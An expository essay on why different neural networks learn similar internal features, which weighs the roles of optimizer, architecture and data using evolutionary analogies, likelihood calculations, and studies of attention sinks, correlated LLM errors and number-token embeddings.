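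Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in that comparison. The earlier experiment started SGD from unusually large weights, which made it almost stop learning as soon as it fitted the training examples. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using only 16 training images. With the large starting weights, SGD classified 83.6% of new images correctly, and guess and check classified 82.8% correctly. With standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check barely changed.

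Blind guessing would give 50%, so even the randomly sampled networks did far better than chance after fitting 16 images. The architecture therefore supplied a large part of the useful bias in this task, and SGD added about 13 percentage points. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but SGD still improved almost all of them.

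Varying the networks' width and depth further separated the optimizer's influence from the architecture's. Widening the layers improved the networks that SGD found but made little difference to the random ones, so that benefit came from the optimizer. Adding layers made the random networks worse, and the SGD networks either got worse or did not improve, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

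The main limitation is the small amount of data. Randomly labelling n images into two classes gets all n labels right with probability 1/2ⁿ, which for 32 images is about one in four billion. Random networks do better, but the number of guesses needed still rises so fast that Peleg and Hein could not go beyond 32 training images. A later study by Yang and colleagues, which used methods from physics and much more data, supported the volume hypothesis.

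Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, investigated whether the amount of data explains the disagreement. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1 and estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method takes a random walk through the weight settings but becomes less and less likely to return to combinations it has already visited often, so it also reaches very rare ones. This let them use up to 600 training images in ten classes. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the typical accuracies on new images were:

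| Training images | Random network that fits them | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The advantage of gradient descent shrank with more data in most of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons, but for a deeper network on the same digits, it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points as the number of images rose from 300 to 600. They conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. However, gradient descent was still at least five points ahead in every comparison with 600 images. Networks with two-valued weights also may not behave like ordinary ones.

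A mathematical result also suggests that there is no general answer. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network that multiplies several tables of weights together to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data, but improves as the number of layers grows, until it is perfect. Peleg and Hein saw the opposite effect of depth in image classifiers, where extra layers hurt the random networks.

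The distinction affects what a researcher should vary when studying a recurring feature. If the feature recurs because the architecture makes it common, it should still appear with a different optimizer but may disappear with a different architecture. If the optimizer is responsible, the feature could recur in very different architectures simply because engineers train nearly all networks with some form of gradient descent, and this would look like strict convergence. None of these experiments compared the networks' internal features, so we can't infer from them how often either happens.

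### A proof that training noise can align networks

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) describes a case in which the optimizer alone causes the agreement. It explains in detail a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks. The layers of these networks only multiply their input by weights and add up the results, without the step that sets negative values to zero, so the whole network can only compute a linear function, however many layers it has.

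Networks that compute the same function can represent their inputs very differently. Suppose a layer has one neuron for brightness and another for redness. If we multiply the redness neuron's incoming weights by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network's answers do not change. But the similarity between two pictures inside the network now depends almost entirely on how red they are. There are infinitely many changes of this kind, so nearly all pairs of equally good networks represent inputs differently.

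Noise in training favors some equally good solutions over others. For example, a network might multiply its input by a and then by b, where the right answer is six times the input plus unpredictable error. Any weights with ab = 6 are equally good on average, but the error in each example still pushes the weights. The push on a is proportional to b and the push on b is proportional to a, so the average squared size of the push is proportional to a² + b². That sum is 37 for weights of 1 and 6, 13 for weights of 2 and 3, and at its minimum of 12 when both weights are √6.

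Earlier mathematical work had shown that SGD with small steps behaves roughly as if it were minimizing

average loss + η × average of ‖∇ℓ‖²,

where η is the step size, ℓ is the loss on a single example, and ‖∇ℓ‖² is the squared size of the push from that example. Among solutions with the same average loss, SGD therefore tends towards those where individual examples push the weights least.

Ziyin and Chuang show that for their linear networks this preference fixes the internal representation completely, apart from rotation and overall scale. If two networks both minimize the combined quantity above, every layer of one matches every layer of the other, even if the networks differ in width, depth and starting weights. Their inputs can also be encoded differently, as long as each encoding is a reversible linear transformation of the same data.

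Others have suggested a preference for simple functions as one explanation for agreement between large models. That cannot explain the agreement here, because all the competing solutions compute the same function. The agreement also cannot be due to matching solutions being common. Almost all of the equally good solutions fail to match, so random sampling would practically never find two that did. Based on a count like F = N_p/N_G, we would expect disagreement, but training produces agreement.

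The matching representation depends on the data, including how the inputs relate to the correct answers, even though it is no better at the task than the others. So agreement caused by the optimizer can still carry information about the data, even if it isn't evidence that other good learners would represent the data the same way.

Ziyin and Chuang list six things that break the perfect match, and several are common in practice. One is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which makes the representation depend on how each network's input was encoded. Another is training without noise. In the example with two weights, perfectly smooth gradient descent leaves a² − b² at its starting value, so networks with different starting weights end up with different solutions. The match also fails if the two networks' data contain different additional information, if their target answers are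 transformed differently, if one of them gets stuck at a poor solution, or if the matching solution is so sharply curved that SGD can't settle there.

The proof also relies on the approximate formula for SGD and does not follow the course of training, so it identifies where training should end up without proving that it gets there. Experiments have confirmed the match in deep linear networks. It is not yet known whether the same mechanism causes much of the partial agreement between ordinary networks.

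### Whether the world is simple too

But the functions that are easy to reach may also usually be the right ones, because networks favour simple functions and the world is also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue this themselves. They think that most problems people care about have a lot of structure, and that this is why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data.

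When researchers replaced more and more of the correct labels in image collections with random ones, the networks could still fit the training images but made more errors on new ones. The probability that random weights would produce the required labels also fell by many orders of magnitude. The correct labels are thus much easier for these networks to reach than scrambled ones, which is some evidence that the networks' bias matches something real about the images.

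But the match depends on the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used training to design the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's summed input into its output. Most of the networks described so far use a rule that sets negative values to zero, and earlier work had traced much of the preference for simple functions to that rule. For image classification, training could hardly improve on it. When the same networks had to predict a handwritten digit's value as a number on a scale, instead of choosing among ten labels, learned activation functions that favoured more complex functions did clearly better. They also helped on 16 tabular datasets, such as records with dates and categories, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees.

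Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers found the usual activation functions by trial and error on popular tasks such as image classification. If so, networks match photographs well partly because engineers kept the designs that worked, as they did with convolution, and we can't assume that networks match other kinds of data as well as they match photographs.

Simplicity can also lead many networks to make the same mistake. If most of the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass, a green background may be a simpler cue than the shape of a cow, and networks trained on them may all learn it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Teney and colleagues found that in such cases different activation functions could steer networks towards different features of the same images, so the features that recurred under the usual activation function were not the only ones networks could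 have learned.

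## When agreement under a shared architecture is evidence about the world

Imagine scientists in another universe who have digital models of Earth's animals and an outline of their family tree, but know nothing about our physics. They notice that sharks and dolphins have the same tapered shape, although dolphins descend from four-legged animals that lacked it. They infer that both animals live in something that resists blunt bodies. Some AI alignment researchers think such scientists could recover a good deal of physics from comparisons like this. They hope convergence can also tell us something about advanced AI before we understand the principles behind it.

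The streamlined outline that sharks and dolphins share is evidence that water resists motion only if the outline depends on the animals' surroundings. If vertebrate development produced it in every habitat, sharks and dolphins would match whether or not water resists motion. Scientists could rule this out by looking at horses, which have a backbone but not the outline, and at squid, which have the outline but no backbone.

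Networks that share an architecture are like a collection of vertebrates. If they all learn the same feature, the cause may be the data or the architecture, and looking at more networks of the same kind may not help decide which.

### Specificity, independence and scope

Powell and Mariscal grade repeated traits on three scales, one of which is specificity, the number of respects in which the repeated forms match. Blubber is a more specific trait than insulation, since fur and feathers also insulate. Vague traits recur easily, so their recurrence is weak evidence. Many different proteins keep body fluids from freezing, but AFP type II, an antifreeze protein with a very particular structure, has also evolved a handful of times, which is harder to dismiss. Saying that two neural networks both detect shapes is similarly vague. A much more specific match would be that both have a family of neurons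 for curves of one size, each tuned to a different angle and connected to earlier neurons in the same way.

Repetitions of a trait are more independent when the lineages share less of the machinery that produces it, so a few independent repetitions are stronger evidence than many Gouldian ones, in which the lineages share much of that machinery. Training one architecture from twenty random starts gives twenty Gouldian repetitions, like the repeated evolution of similar lizards on the Caribbean islands. To make the repetitions more independent, researchers have to change the architecture, the optimizer or the training data.

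A trait's scope is how common the conditions for its appearance are, and it is limited by the rarest condition the trait needs. Ant mimicry has evolved far more often than vessels that carry water, but its scope is narrower because it needs ants, while the vessels depend on physics that is the same everywhere. Similarly, a detector for a photo agency's watermark might appear in every network trained on one collection of pictures and in none trained on another, while an edge detector needs only pictures of things that have edges.

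A trait can rank high on one scale and low on another. The tapered outline has great scope and independence but is not very specific, while the flowers that attract hummingbirds are specific but evolved only among fairly close relatives. Powell and Mariscal consider image-forming eyes one of the best cases against Gould because these eyes rank high on all three scales.

### How far agreement can shift the odds

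Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, measure evidence with the law of likelihood. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. To update the odds of the first hypothesis against the second, we multiply them by this ratio.

Suppose that n networks with one architecture all learn a certain feature, and we want to know whether a corresponding regularity exists in the world. Let q be the chance that this architecture produces the feature whatever the data. If it does not, the networks are free, and each learns the feature with probability a if the regularity exists and b if it doesn't. The ratio is then

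[q + (1 − q)aⁿ] / [q + (1 − q)bⁿ].

The numerator of this fraction is at most 1 and the denominator is at least q, so agreement can multiply the odds by at most 1/q, however many networks agree.

Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. Two agreeing networks then multiply the odds by 81 if q is 0, by about 7.6 if q is 0.1, and by about 1.8 if q is 0.5. Someone who initially gave the regularity a one in eleven chance would raise that to 89%, 43% or 15%, respectively. These numbers are invented, and q would be hard to estimate for a real feature, but in this example even a modest suspicion about the architecture makes the agreement much weaker evidence.

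A more specific feature does not remove the limit. If free networks had only a 1% chance of learning the feature without the regularity, agreement between two networks would multiply the odds by 8,100 when q is 0. But when q is 0.1, the factor would rise only from 7.6 to 8.3. Specificity helps much more if it also makes the architecture less likely to produce the feature by itself, which may often be the case.

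Adding networks can weaken the evidence. With q at 0.1, the factor is 4.8 for one network and 7.6 for two, but 4.1 for ten and 2.1 for twenty. Free networks miss the feature a tenth of the time even when the regularity exists, so finding it in all twenty networks makes it more likely that the architecture is forcing the result.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the same effect with an imaginary Roman pot made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element identifies the origin correctly 70% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Five positive results in a row make a British origin about 95% likely. Twenty in a row reduce that to about 62%, because the pot then probably came from one of those workshops. Gunn and colleagues find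 the same reasoning in a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if the judges voted unanimously for death.

If 18 of the twenty networks learned the feature instead of all of them, the factor in this calculation would rise to nearly two quadrillion, because the two failures would show that the architecture doesn't force the feature. That factor is unrealistically large because the calculation assumes that an architecture either always produces the feature or leaves it entirely to the data. A real architecture might produce it in 90% of runs whatever the data, and we would then expect about 18 successes out of twenty with or without the regularity.

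Changing the architecture helps more than adding runs. If each of two architectures has an independent chance q of producing the feature by itself, the chance that both do is q², so the limit rises to 1/q². The table compares two networks that share an architecture with two that do not, again with a at 0.9 and b at 0.1.

| Chance q | Same architecture | Limit for one architecture | Different architectures | Limit for two architectures |
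|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | none | 81 | none |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 10 | 23 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.0 | 4 |

With q at 0.1, one network of each kind is better evidence than any number of agreeing networks of one kind, as Powell and Mariscal's rule about independent repetitions would suggest. But the chances must be independent. If two architectures share a component, and there is a 5% chance that this component produces the feature in both, the factor can't exceed 20. Adding more architectures with the same component would not raise that limit.

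### A shared component in different models

Language models from different developers often have many attention heads that give much of their attention to the first token of a text, even when that token has no important meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found it in the GPT-2, LLaMA, Mistral, Pythia and OPT families, including a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters.

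A head counted as having a sink if later tokens gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In a text of 64 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would give it about 7%. By this measure, 99% of the heads in the base version of LLaMA3-8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% did on random tokens.

Softmax seems to cause attention sinks. It turns an attention head's scores into positive weights that add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to do still has to put its attention somewhere. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that this can make sinks unavoidable, using a task where a model has to output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else.

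To output zero, a head could attend to ordinary tokens and erase their content, but then it could not output that content at the trigger. The first token has no content in this task, so attending to it is safe. Ran-Milo proved that any one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must almost always put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do so at some position. If the attention weights don't have to add up to one, a model can solve the task perfectly without an attention sink.

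Gu and colleagues had already seen this difference in language models they trained. When they replaced softmax attention with a version whose weights need not add up to one, no attention sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters.

Five model families have the attention sink, but all of them use softmax, so they amount to little more than one case as evidence that the sink reflects something about language. Simply counting families might have made that evidence look strong, especially since the sink is useful and fairly specific.

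### Constraints that fix and constraints that narrow

Every architecture limits what a network can learn, but agreement among networks that share one can still be evidence about the world. A camera also limits every picture it takes. It flattens the scene, cuts it off at the frame and leaves out infrared light, yet the photograph still shows what was in front of the lens. But a scratch on the lens also appears in every photograph, so a feature that recurs may come from the camera rather than the scene.

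If the scene changed, everything in the photograph except the scratch would change. Similarly, a constraint fixes a feature if the network would learn that feature just as often from different data. It merely narrows the options if the data still affect which feature the network learns. Only constraints that fix a feature contribute to the 1/q limit.

A constraint that narrows what networks can learn makes each network weaker evidence, but many networks can make up for it. Suppose an architecture favours a feature, so that a network learns it with probability 0.95 if the regularity exists and 0.6 if it doesn't. One network that learns the feature multiplies the odds that the regularity exists by only about 1.6. Ten multiply them by about 99, if the networks are otherwise independent. Gunn and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the test still works on the contaminated pots, but less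 well. There, confidence falls after the first few positive results, then climbs back towards certainty as more come in.

In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of changing the data. People notice a small tilt more easily in a horizontal or vertical line than in a diagonal one. The researchers measured how much the activations in three image classifiers, two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, changed when they slightly turned a striped pattern. All three were most sensitive near the horizontal and the vertical, the most common orientations in photographs. The same architectures with random weights did not show this pattern.

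They then trained networks on photographs turned by 45 degrees. The networks became more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to horizontals and verticals, so the data were responsible for much of the pattern. But the networks kept some of the original preference. Benjamin and colleagues found that a preference of this kind can arise because some networks, such as AlexNet, summarise overlapping patches of the picture on a rectangular grid, so the architecture was also responsible for part of the pattern.

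Colour gave a cleaner result. The networks were most sensitive to changes among the hues that were common in their training photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on pictures with every hue shifted by 90 degrees around the colour wheel showed a matching shift in sensitivity. There is no obvious way a rectangular grid would favour one hue over another.

Even a fixed feature may carry some information about the world if engineers chose the architecture to suit it. Gunn and colleagues consider what would happen if 80% of the contaminated pots were British. A long run of positive results would then leave the probability of a British origin at 80% instead of 50%, because the contamination itself would be evidence of origin. Convolution provides similar evidence because engineers kept it after it worked on photographs. That evidence comes from the engineers' experience, so training the same architecture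 again does not strengthen it.

### From the data to the world

If the data determine a feature, agreement between networks is evidence about the data, which may not represent the world. Benjamin and colleagues trained networks on tilted photographs, and the networks correctly learned the orientations in those photographs, which differed from the orientations in the world. A collection of photographs can also be misleading without anyone altering it, for example if most of the cows in it stand on grass.

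Let d be the chance that a dataset would contain the regularity even if the world did not. Agreement among networks trained on that dataset can then multiply the odds that the regularity exists in the world by at most 1/d, whatever their architectures. If d is 0.2, the limit is 5. The remedy is to also train networks on a second dataset that somebody else gathered for another purpose, because the same accident is unlikely to affect both.

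If a researcher already knows what to look for, it may be simpler to examine the data directly. Benjamin and colleagues, for example, could count the hues in ImageNet without any network. Shared features are more useful when nobody knew what to count, as with the neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Such features suggest a regularity that researchers can then look for in new pictures.

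Another objection is that a feature can lower the training loss without representing anything true. Attention sinks, for example, are useful because of softmax. In a language model, a feature may also be useful because of what people believe. Many web pages repeat the myth that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and a model that has learned the myth will predict those pages better. If ten models learn it, their agreement is good evidence that people write it, but no evidence that it is correct.

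A dolphin's body shape is evidence about water because the shape is useful there. A useful feature is always evidence of something that makes it useful, but it is hard to find out whether that something is the world, people's opinions of the world, or another part of the network.

Some recurring features may not owe their strength to usefulness. Benjamin and colleagues analysed a simple linear network that learns to reproduce patches of photographs. The perfect solution treats every pattern in the patches equally, but gradient descent learns the patterns that vary most first, at a rate proportional to their standard deviation. Training normally stops before the network has learned the rest equally well. Networks trained this way will therefore share a greater sensitivity to the patterns that vary most, even though the task does not require it. The shared sensitivity reflects the statistics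 of the photographs, but it isn't evidence that those patterns mattered more for the task.

### Shared training text

Ludwig Wittgenstein described a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Orzack and Sober (2001), in *Adaptation, Phylogenetic Inertia, and the Method of Controlled Comparisons*, use the joke to illustrate that evidence accumulates only when it is independent. Language models from different companies may not provide independent evidence either, because their developers draw on much of the same web text.

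Agreement on wrong answers is a better measure of how serious this is, because even completely independent models would agree on correct answers. Two models that picked at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports much more agreement between some pairs. Two Llama 3 models, one of which Meta built on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong in one set of tests. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87%, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

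Models agreed on more of their errors if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when they differed in these ways. Shared training text may explain this. Alternatively, many of the questions that accurate models still get wrong may be misleading or have mistaken answer keys, in which case even independent models would give the same "wrong" answer.

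*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with an average of 0.77. They were just as high when questions whose answers the models might have seen in training were excluded. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

If k forecasters make errors of the same typical size with a correlation of r between each pair, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error to

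(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of what it is for one forecaster. For the three language models this is 85%, compared with 33% for three independent forecasters. They are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of further models with the same correlation could be worth more than 1.3. People with a correlation of 0.2 could be worth up to five.

Part of the correlation probably comes from events that surprise everyone, and so make everyone wrong in the same direction, rather than from training. But these events affect people's errors too, so they can't easily explain why the models' errors are so much more alike than people's.

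### What useless similarities reveal

Shared errors are informative for a reason Darwin gave in *On the Origin of Species*. Sober (2010) explains in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin* that the tailbone shared by humans and monkeys is good evidence of a common ancestor because it is no use to humans. The torpedo shape shared by sharks and dolphins is almost no evidence of a common ancestor, since selection would favour that shape in large ocean predators whether or not they were related.

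A similarity that the environment would produce anyway may be evidence about the environment, but it is weak evidence of shared ancestry. Ancestry is a better explanation for similarities that the environment would not produce. For example, if two chatbots keep giving characters in their stories the same unusual surname, they probably learned it from the same text or one learned it from the other, because the name isn't useful for anything.

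Sober and Steel quantify this. If two species have no common ancestor and each has a trait with probability p, both have it with probability p². If they have a very recent common ancestor, they almost certainly match, so both have it with probability close to p. The match therefore favours common ancestry by a factor of about 1/p, which is 1.1 for a trait found in nine species out of ten and 1,000 for a trait found in one in a thousand. As with the limit of 1/q, a match is weak evidence for one explanation if it was also likely under the other.

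Older ancestors leave weaker traces. In one simple model, the factor is

1 + ((1 − p)/p)e^(−2rt),

where t is the time since the common ancestor and r is the rate at which the trait changes. It starts at 1/p and falls towards 1 as the lineages have more time to lose what they inherited.

Darwin went too far in calling useful similarities almost valueless as evidence of ancestry. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code to translate DNA into proteins, and biologists regard this as strong evidence of common ancestry even though the code is essential to them. Sober and Steel explain this by distinguishing two kinds of selection. A match is weak evidence of ancestry if selection pushes lineages towards the trait from wherever they start. If selection mainly keeps each lineage in the state it already has, the match is stronger evidence than a match on a neutral trait with the same frequency.

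A shared feature's usefulness therefore doesn't show where it came from. If two models inherited an internal code from the same base model, further training could preserve it in both because changing one part of the code would break the other parts.

Darwin also used related species to test explanations based on usefulness. Young mammals have flexible seams between their skull bones, which help them pass through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have the seams too. As Sober reconstructs the argument, the seams were probably present in the ancestors of mammals before live birth evolved, so live birth can't be the reason they first appeared. Similarly, if a feature supposedly exists because of some regularity in the data, researchers can look for the feature in a network of the same architecture trained on data without that regularity.

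Agreement between networks is evidence about the world only if each network starts from fresh weights. Penguins have wings but do not fly, which is consistent with wings having evolved for flight, because penguins inherited theirs from birds that flew. A fine-tuned model may similarly keep a feature from its base model long after training has stopped using the data that produced it.

### Controlled comparisons

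Orzack and Sober begin by imagining a biologist who looks at 20 species of bear and finds that the ten in cold climates have long fur and the ten in warm climates have short fur. How strongly this suggests that fur length is an adaptation to climate depends on the species' ancestry. If the ten long-haired species inherited their fur from one ancestor and the ten short-haired species from another, the biologist may have only two independent cases. Biologists call this influence of ancestors on their descendants phylogenetic inertia.

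Biologists can separate the effects of climate and ancestry by varying one while holding the other constant. They compare bears with the same ancestry in different climates to test the effect of climate, and bears with different ancestry in the same climate to test the effect of ancestry. They can only use the combinations that evolution has left, and some may not exist.

Researchers who study networks can create the missing combinations. The simplest design trains two architectures, A and B, on data with the regularity and on data without it:

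| Where the feature appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In both architectures, but only with the regularity | The regularity |
| In A only, with or without the regularity | Architecture A |
| In A only, and only with the regularity | The regularity and architecture A together |
| In every network | Something all the runs share, such as the optimizer or another property of the data |

Each combination needs several runs, since a feature may be missing from one network by chance. The relevant measure is how much the share of networks with the feature changes between combinations.

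Two studies each carried out part of this design. Gu and colleagues changed the attention mechanism but kept the training text, and the attention sinks disappeared. Benjamin and colleagues trained the same architecture on different photographs, and the networks' sensitivity to hue changed with the photographs. The result for orientation was mixed, which a single yes-or-no test would not have shown.

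The comparison can mislead if a change also stops the network from learning its task. Gu and colleagues varied weight decay in small models of about 60 million parameters. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 18% to 41%. At 5.0 the sinks were almost gone, but the loss had risen from 3.7 to 5.2, so the models were much worse at predicting text. If a network has learned little, the absence of a feature is poor evidence about what caused that feature in other networks. Researchers should compare networks that perform about equally well, or at least report each one's performance.

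It can also be hard to remove one regularity from the data without changing the rest. Rotating a photograph changes the direction of its edges but keeps the objects in it. Realistic photographs of a world without solid objects are harder to produce, and the problem is often worse for text. To test whether number features in language models come from the way people write numbers, for instance, researchers would have to change the numbers throughout the training text without making the surrounding sentences false.

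## How different language models come to represent numbers alike

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights. Many models have a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999. In these models, 375 is a single symbol, and nothing in the symbol shows that the number ends in 5 or comes after 374. A model can only learn these facts from how people use the number in the training text.

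Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined what very different models learn about number tokens. They compared the result to the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives. They also trained their own models, varying the training text, architecture and optimizer, which makes this a fuller controlled comparison than the studies of attention sinks and hue.

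### Periods of two, five and ten

Suppose we line up the embeddings in numerical order and follow one entry of the list. If it runs 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on, it repeats with a period of 2. A Fourier transform detects this by multiplying the sequence by a wave and adding up the products. With the wave +1, −1, +1, −1, the products are 3, −1, 3, −1, which add up to a large total over many numbers. If the sequence has no such rhythm, the products mostly cancel. For N numbers with embeddings e(n), the result for a wave of period T is

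F(1/T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) e^(−2πin/T).

The power at that period is the squared size of F, summed over all entries of the embedding. A spike is a period with much more power than its neighbours.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included the transformers GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and four language models with other designs: Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear. Word embeddings from GloVe and FastText, two older methods that don't use a deep network, had the spikes too. The same spikes appeared without a model when Fu and colleagues applied the transform to a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

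People create this pattern by favouring round numbers. A speaker may describe an audience of 99 as "about 100", and packs of ten are more common than packs of eleven. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed over 1.7 million numbers and found that round ones are more common than others of similar size. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, found that roundness also affects how often numbers appear in Dutch, German and French.

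A surplus of multiples of ten is enough to produce all three spikes. A count that jumps at every tenth number and stays flat in between is a sum of waves that each fit into ten a whole number of times, including those with periods 10, 5 and 2. The shorter periods would therefore appear even if people didn't favor even numbers or numbers ending in 5. A spike in a model's embeddings may mean only that the model has learned how common each number is.

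### Sorting numbers by remainder

A more demanding test is whether a simple classifier can work out a number's remainder from its embedding. The remainder after division by ten, for example, is the number's last digit. Fu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on some numbers and tested them on others. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries for each possible remainder and chooses the remainder with the highest sum. They reported Cohen's kappa, here multiplied by 100 so a perfect score is 100. For last digits, a kappa of 85.4 means the classifier was right about 87% of the time.

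Fu and colleagues proved a theorem that connects the two properties. They divided the numbers into T groups by remainder and defined Φ as the total power at the periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on, down to T/(T − 1). They showed that Φ/N equals the variance of the group averages. If Φ is zero, all the groups have the same average and the classifier can't tell them apart. If Φ is large, the averages are far apart, but the groups may still overlap because the numbers within each one are widely scattered. Sorting the numbers therefore requires a spike, but a spike of any size may not be enough.

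The first half is true of logistic regression, the method they used to fit the classifiers, but the theorem is worded slightly too strongly because it covers every linear classifier. If the numbers 0 to 5 had the embeddings −1, 0, −1, 0, 2 and 0, the even and odd groups would both average zero, but a cut at −0.5 would still sort five of the six numbers correctly.

The proof of the second half uses an example that also works with small numbers. Take the numbers from 0 to 24 and divide by 5, so that each number is n = r + 5m, where r is the remainder. Let the embedding be a single value,

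e(n) = Ar + Bm.

If A is 1, some of the values are:

| Number | Remainder | Value if B = 0.1 | Value if B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 1.2 | 21 |

When B is 0.1, all the numbers with remainder 0 lie between 0 and 0.4, those with remainder 1 lie between 1 and 1.4, and so on, so four cuts separate the five groups perfectly. When B is 10, the numbers lie in their usual order, so the remainders run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most five stretches, and it gets at most 9 of the 25 numbers right, compared with 5 for guessing. But neighbouring group averages are 1 apart in both cases, so Φ is 50 in both. A researcher who looked only at the power at these periods could not tell the two cases apart.

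### Changing the text

Fu and colleagues trained models with around 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. With the text unaltered, a transformer's embeddings gave a kappa of 96.1 for remainders after division by 2, 63.5 for 5 and 85.4 for 10. For 3, 7 and 9 the classifiers were near chance. The researchers then limited or altered what the model could learn from:

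| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in view at once | 77.2 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers in view at once | 53.0 |
| Only one number in view at once | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

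The spikes were almost the same in all eight conditions. The random draws kept the overall frequency of each number, which is evidently enough to produce the spikes. Learning last digits, however, requires more than one kind of context. A model trained without any two numbers appearing together could still learn something from the words around each number. When the numbers came from other documents, the model could not learn from those words, but it could still learn a little from the order of the numbers.

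The last two conditions fill the text with false sentences, such as one in which a week has 640 days. The other conditions restrict how much text the model processes at once without changing the wording, so they are better evidence that context matters.

### Changing the architecture and the optimizer

Fu and colleagues also trained other architectures on the same text. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent networks, which read a text in order and carry a summary forward. The LSTM is a recurrent design from 1997. Muon and AdamW are two optimizers that developers use for language models. The kappas for the last digit were:

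| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | near 0 |

The choice of optimizer changed the score by up to 13 points, and neither optimizer was better for every architecture. The LSTM failed completely, although its power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Its embeddings resembled the case with B = 10. The embeddings within each group varied so much in some directions that the groups overlapped. The LSTM's pattern of spikes also closely matched that of the counts of each number in the text, so it had probably learned little about numbers except how common they are.

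An LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 also failed, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the cause was the network's design rather than its capacity. This is weak evidence, since a smaller network would also fail if the larger one was already too small. A second experiment is more convincing. They gave the 12-layer LSTM residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output without extra weights, and kappa rose to 85 for telling odd from even and to 39 for the last digit.

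The transformer and the two newer recurrent networks all have residual connections, so their agreement is less independent than their different designs suggest. Residual connections aren't strictly necessary, though, since Word2vec, an older method with no stack of layers, reached 29.3 on the same text.

### Learning from addition alone

Models can also acquire these features without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition problems. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the classifiers were nearly perfect for 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers. When every number and sum fitted into one three-digit token, the classifiers stayed near chance. Results also varied between runs with AdamW, where the model suddenly learned to solve new problems in one run but never did in the other.

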